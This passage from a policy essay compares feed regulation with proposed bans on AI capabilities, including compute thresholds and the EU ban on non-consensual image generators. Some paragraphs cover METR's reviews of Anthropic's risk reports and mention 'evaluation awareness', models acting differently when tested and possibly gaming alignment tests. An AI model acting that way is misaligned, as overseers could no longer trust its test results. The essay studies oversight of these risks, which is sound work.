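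The proposal is not binding unless governments adopt it, and no agreement of this kind appears close. The US government opposed the idea from the start. Two days after the call, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as a demand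 for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense.

The case for prohibiting a capability is strongest when the danger comes from the system itself. A ban on misuse works by punishing the person responsible. If a superintelligent system acted against the wishes of everyone who controlled it, there might be no such person, and punishment might come too late. Such a ban would therefore miss the risk that most worries the signatories.

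Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a debate with the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that superintelligence is too vague a concept for a law and that a ban could block valuable technology. The vagueness is a serious problem because a regulator can measure whether a system beats humans at particular tests, but there is no agreed list of "essentially all cognitive tasks". A law would also need a measure that works before a system is finished, since the signatories want to prevent its development.

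Proposed restrictions are usually based on computing power. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part in a government testing programme before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not itself prohibit any level of ability, and it does not appear to have become law.

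Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitor smaller ones down to 10²², and put any group of more than 16 advanced chips under supervision. The numbers fit together. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 16 of them running constantly would need about two years to reach 10²⁴:

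10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 723 days

Inspectors would look for chips and data centres, which are easier to find than abilities. However, the limit would also stop large models that pose little danger, and better training methods would let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. The draft therefore also restricts research into such methods. Enforcing that would require monitoring what researchers work on as well as which chips they use.

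## Which lessons from feed rules carry over to prohibitions on AI capabilities?

Governments have restricted feeds since 2022 but have prohibited very few AI capabilities, so the feed rules are some of the best available evidence on how such prohibitions might work. They suggest five lessons:

1. A ban needs a definition tied to something an inspector can observe, because companies redesign their products up to its edge.
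2. A right to opt out changes little unless the default changes too.
3. Rules that arrive after a business depends on a feature face delays and lawsuits.
4. Auditors whom a company hires check that a control exists more readily than that it works.
5. A rule for one group or territory needs a reliable boundary.

### How alike are feeds and AI models?

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) argues for the comparison and treats most of the differences it lists between social media and generative AI as matters of degree. One difference makes AI easier to regulate, because an AI company can check its system's output before the user receives it, whereas social networks mostly moderate posts after publication.

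*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that the DSA suits generative AI better than the EU's AI Act does, because the DSA sets duties by a platform's size and requires disclosure and independent audits. Setting duties by size makes sense for AI's influence on public debate, which grows with its audience. But size is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, since one person with a downloaded model can offer an app that makes fake nude images from photographs of people.

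There are also good reasons to reject the comparison. A feed runs on the company's servers, so the company can change it for every user at once, and researchers can examine it with test accounts. An AI model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. If a developer publishes the weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can take them back.

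Engineers also know which data their feed uses, because they supply it, but they may not know everything a model can do until someone finds the right prompt or connects the model to other software. While only TikTok can change TikTok's feed, several developers may have models with the same capability, so a ban has to reach all of them.

Most feed rules also ban nothing outright. The EU and China require companies to offer an alternative to the personalised feed. New York's and California's laws come closest to a ban, but parents can lift the restrictions, and New York's law has not taken effect. The evidence is therefore mostly about how companies respond when they must offer users a choice, and much less about how they respond when they must give something up.

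### Definitions and measurement

New York's definition of an addictive feed is easier to check than the Commission's demand for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender, but it leaves an endless stream of popular videos legal.

AI rules involve the same trade-off. In China's rules on companion chatbots, the two-hour reminder is easy to check, unlike the ban on damaging users' real relationships. Vague duties can still be useful, because they cover products that legislators did not foresee. The DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks covers what *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls a "long list of broad and ambiguous topics", and the Commission used it against infinite scroll without needing a specific rule. But the Commission took about two years to reach its first findings.

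A limit on general ability is harder to define than either kind of feed rule, because measurements of ability are imprecise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracks how much AI speeds up its own research. In a public document in August 2026, it said the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

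Suppose a law had forbidden Anthropic to improve its models more than twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic and a regulator could have looked at the same scores and honestly disagreed about whether the company was breaking the law.

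Companies can also move a limit that they set themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's safety policy, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions went from simple statements to more specific ones. This may well be an improvement, since more specific thresholds are easier to check, but a legal limit would need a definition that the company cannot edit.

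Even a good definition depends on tests that reflect normal use. Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that "evaluation awareness", a model's tendency to behave differently when it recognises a test, may be more common than the company believes. A social network could treat test accounts differently only if someone there arranged it, but an AI model can give misleading test results without anyone at the company intending it.

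### Defaults

When X showed its two feeds side by side, only 24% of active American users were on the chronological one, and most opt-outs are much harder to find. The lesson that most users don't opt out applies almost unchanged to AI products that may harm their users. If teenagers have to switch on a companion chatbot's time limit themselves, few probably will.

A safer default works much less well for products that people use to harm others. Defaults work because most people don't care enough to change them, but someone who wants a fake nude image of a classmate does care. Suppose an image generator has a filter that users can turn off, and 1,000 of its million users want to make such images. If 900 of them turn the filter off and almost everyone else leaves it on, the company can truthfully report that over 99% of users have kept it on, even though it stops only 100 of the 1,000 people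 it was meant to stop.

Defaults matter for developers as well as users, so the lesson about opt-outs applies even to a prohibition, which leaves users no choice. Chinese companies file recommendation algorithms after launch, whereas providers of companion chatbots must submit a safety assessment before launch. If a company does nothing, its feed is already on the market, but it cannot lawfully release its chatbot. When a rule requires proof before release, the company bears the burden of delay, and it has the most information and a strong reason to act quickly.

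### Timing

California's feed ban was out of force for at least eight months because of litigation, and New York's will start 31 months after the governor signed it. Such delays would matter more for AI because the technology changes while legislators and courts work. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, 31 months would bring as much progress as about 62 months at the old rate. METR would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which would make 31 months equivalent to about 40 or 93.

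But the feed evidence doesn't show that rules always stall when the product came first. New York's delay came from writing the rules. At least six large Chinese platforms had businesses that depended on feeds, but they changed their products within six months of the campaign on algorithms because Chinese companies have little chance of contesting such demands. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent took effect about nine months after the Council adopted its position, although such apps already existed. Few established companies would want to defend that business in public. How much companies would lose and whether they can sue seem to matter more than whether the product came before the law.

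Early rules have problems too, because legislators must define something that does not exist yet and justify banning it without evidence of harm. Evidence is already a problem for feed bans, since no experiment has taken personalised feeds away from minors. California's moratorium on chatbot toys is one compromise. It stops the product before it becomes popular but expires in 2031, so legislators will have to look at the evidence again.

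### What METR could and could not see

The accounting firm EY confirmed that Instagram had an accessible control over recommendations but did not measure how much the control changed them. Audits of AI safeguards can have the same limitation. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. The gap led Anthropic to worsen its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. An auditor who had only checked that Anthropic used classifiers would have missed the gap.

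In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

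That October review, which describes itself as "relatively lightweight", relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much better access for its November work. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied data on training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual data requests, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

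This access let METR see benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, which changed what it could conclude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. Researchers can test a feed by opening an account, but a chatbot account gives no access to the more capable model that the company may be using internally.

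METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

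Outside evaluators can therefore do more than superficial checks. The first audits under the DSA were shallow, probably largely because of the auditors' methods and incentives. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. EY earned a fee from the companies it audited, while METR could criticise Anthropic without losing one. But METR depended on Anthropic for access, which could also make an evaluator cautious.

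METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered, but not the underlying evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as quoted by Brinsa. The much deeper November assessment had many redactions, while the lightweight October review had none. Two reviews can't establish a pattern, but an evaluator with more access will usually have more that it can't publish.

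Anthropic redacted the information on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redactions may also benefit Anthropic commercially, but the safety concern is real and has no close equivalent for feeds. If Instagram published the weights in its ranking formula, spammers might exploit them, but rival feeds would hardly become more dangerous.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the problem is more basic than redaction. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests reflect a safer model or one that training has taught to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce and publish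 evidence, which would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the company. For the DSA, by contrast, Solarova and colleagues could propose a simple test that compares what two accounts see after both switch off personalisation.

A prohibition could make the evaluator's job easier than METR's was, because whether a model can do a specific thing is a narrower question than how risky a company is. The evaluator would also need legal powers that METR lacks. The Commission obtained internal documents from TikTok for its findings on rabbit holes, and could use them without publishing them all. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. For AI, the DSA's investigative powers look like a better precedent than its yearly audits.

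### Boundaries

Age checks for feeds wrongly refuse some adults and let some minors through. Rules on AI companions for minors will need the same checks and will have the same errors. Meta remembers a user's choice of feed in the Netherlands but not in Belgium.

Gaps in a ban do more damage when the product can harm people other than its user. If a teenager in New York gets a personalised feed through a VPN, any harm falls mainly on that teenager, and the ban still protects other teenagers. But a New York ban on an AI model doesn't protect a New York hospital from someone abroad who uses the model to attack it.

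For the most dangerous capabilities, even a single exception might be enough. Suppose ten developers could build a prohibited system, and each has an independent 5% chance of evading the ban. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A feed ban that failed for 5% of minors would be a success by any reasonable standard.

However, finding ten developers is much easier than identifying every 15-year-old. The companies that build the most capable models are well known, and the models need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Restricting developers could therefore be more reliable than restricting users, as long as the capability stays expensive to build and nobody copies the weights.

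### Applied to sexual images made without consent

The EU's ban on these systems fits the lesson about definitions well, because regulators can test for breaches with prompts. An app can't escape the ban by calling itself a clothing preview, since the ban doesn't depend only on stated purpose. Disputes are more likely to be about how good the safeguards must be.

Testing can estimate the maximum rate at which a model produces forbidden images. If a fraction *p* of prompts produces one, the chance that *n* random prompts produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. So if 3,000 prompts produce no forbidden image, a regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one prompt in 1,000 would. A million attempts could still produce up to about 1,000 forbidden images. The calculation assumes that the regulator's prompts resemble those of real users, but people who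 share tricks online will get forbidden images more often than random prompting would. Regulators would have to repeat the tests as new tricks appear and whenever a company changes its model.

Regulators can run these tests themselves, so the ban depends much less on hired auditors than the DSA's opt-out does. Lawsuits seem less likely than over feeds, since general image generators can stay on the market and lose only a use that few of their makers want to defend. Users must not be able to turn off the safeguards, because the person who needs protection is the person in the photograph, not the user.

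The ban's weak point is that someone can download an image model, retrain it and use it at home, where tests of commercial services don't apply. App stores could at least remove the easiest tools, and China already makes them check that companion chatbots have filed their safety assessments. But each image harms a particular person, so a ban that stops most of them is still worth having, just as a feed ban can work without stopping everyone.

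### Applied to systems above a named level of ability

A ban on superintelligence would have to work before anyone had a finished system to test, so legislators would need to regulate a proxy such as computing power, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty limits.

New York defined addictive feeds by the data they use rather than by whether they are addictive, much as a limit on computing power would restrict AI training by the number of calculations rather than by the ability it produces. Inspectors can check both measures, but neither covers everything the rules are meant to restrict. Popular videos can hold a teenager's attention without her data, and better training methods can raise ability without more calculations. There is some evidence for the second point: Brinsa reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation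 for Anthropic's recent acceleration. A limit on computing power would still slow developers down, but officials would have to lower it repeatedly as methods improved, and each reduction could start a new dispute.

Direct tests of ability could supplement the limit, but they become less useful as models improve. According to ai.rud.is, the newest models score near the top of Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research, so the tests no longer distinguish between them. Developers could also cross the limit with a model they use only internally, so inspectors would need a legal right to access at least as good as METR had in November.

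Unlike a feed ban, a ban on superintelligence would take no product away from users, because nobody sells it yet. But AI companies and their investors already depend on steady progress towards more capable systems, and they would probably resist any limit close to their current models. Some industry leaders have asked for a slower pace, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026, whereas TikTok and Meta have fought limits on their feeds. A company can support a limit that also binds its competitors while opposing one that applies only to itself. Chinese delivery apps, for example, each waited for the others to change first.

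A ban on superintelligence would have to be international. A user in Belgium loses little when the Dutch rules on Facebook stop at the border, but a ban that covered only the EU would leave Europeans exposed to a system built elsewhere. Cotra also thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI will probably require industry-wide, international technical standards. Feed rules offer no precedent, because the EU, China and the US states each wrote their own without needing the others to agree.
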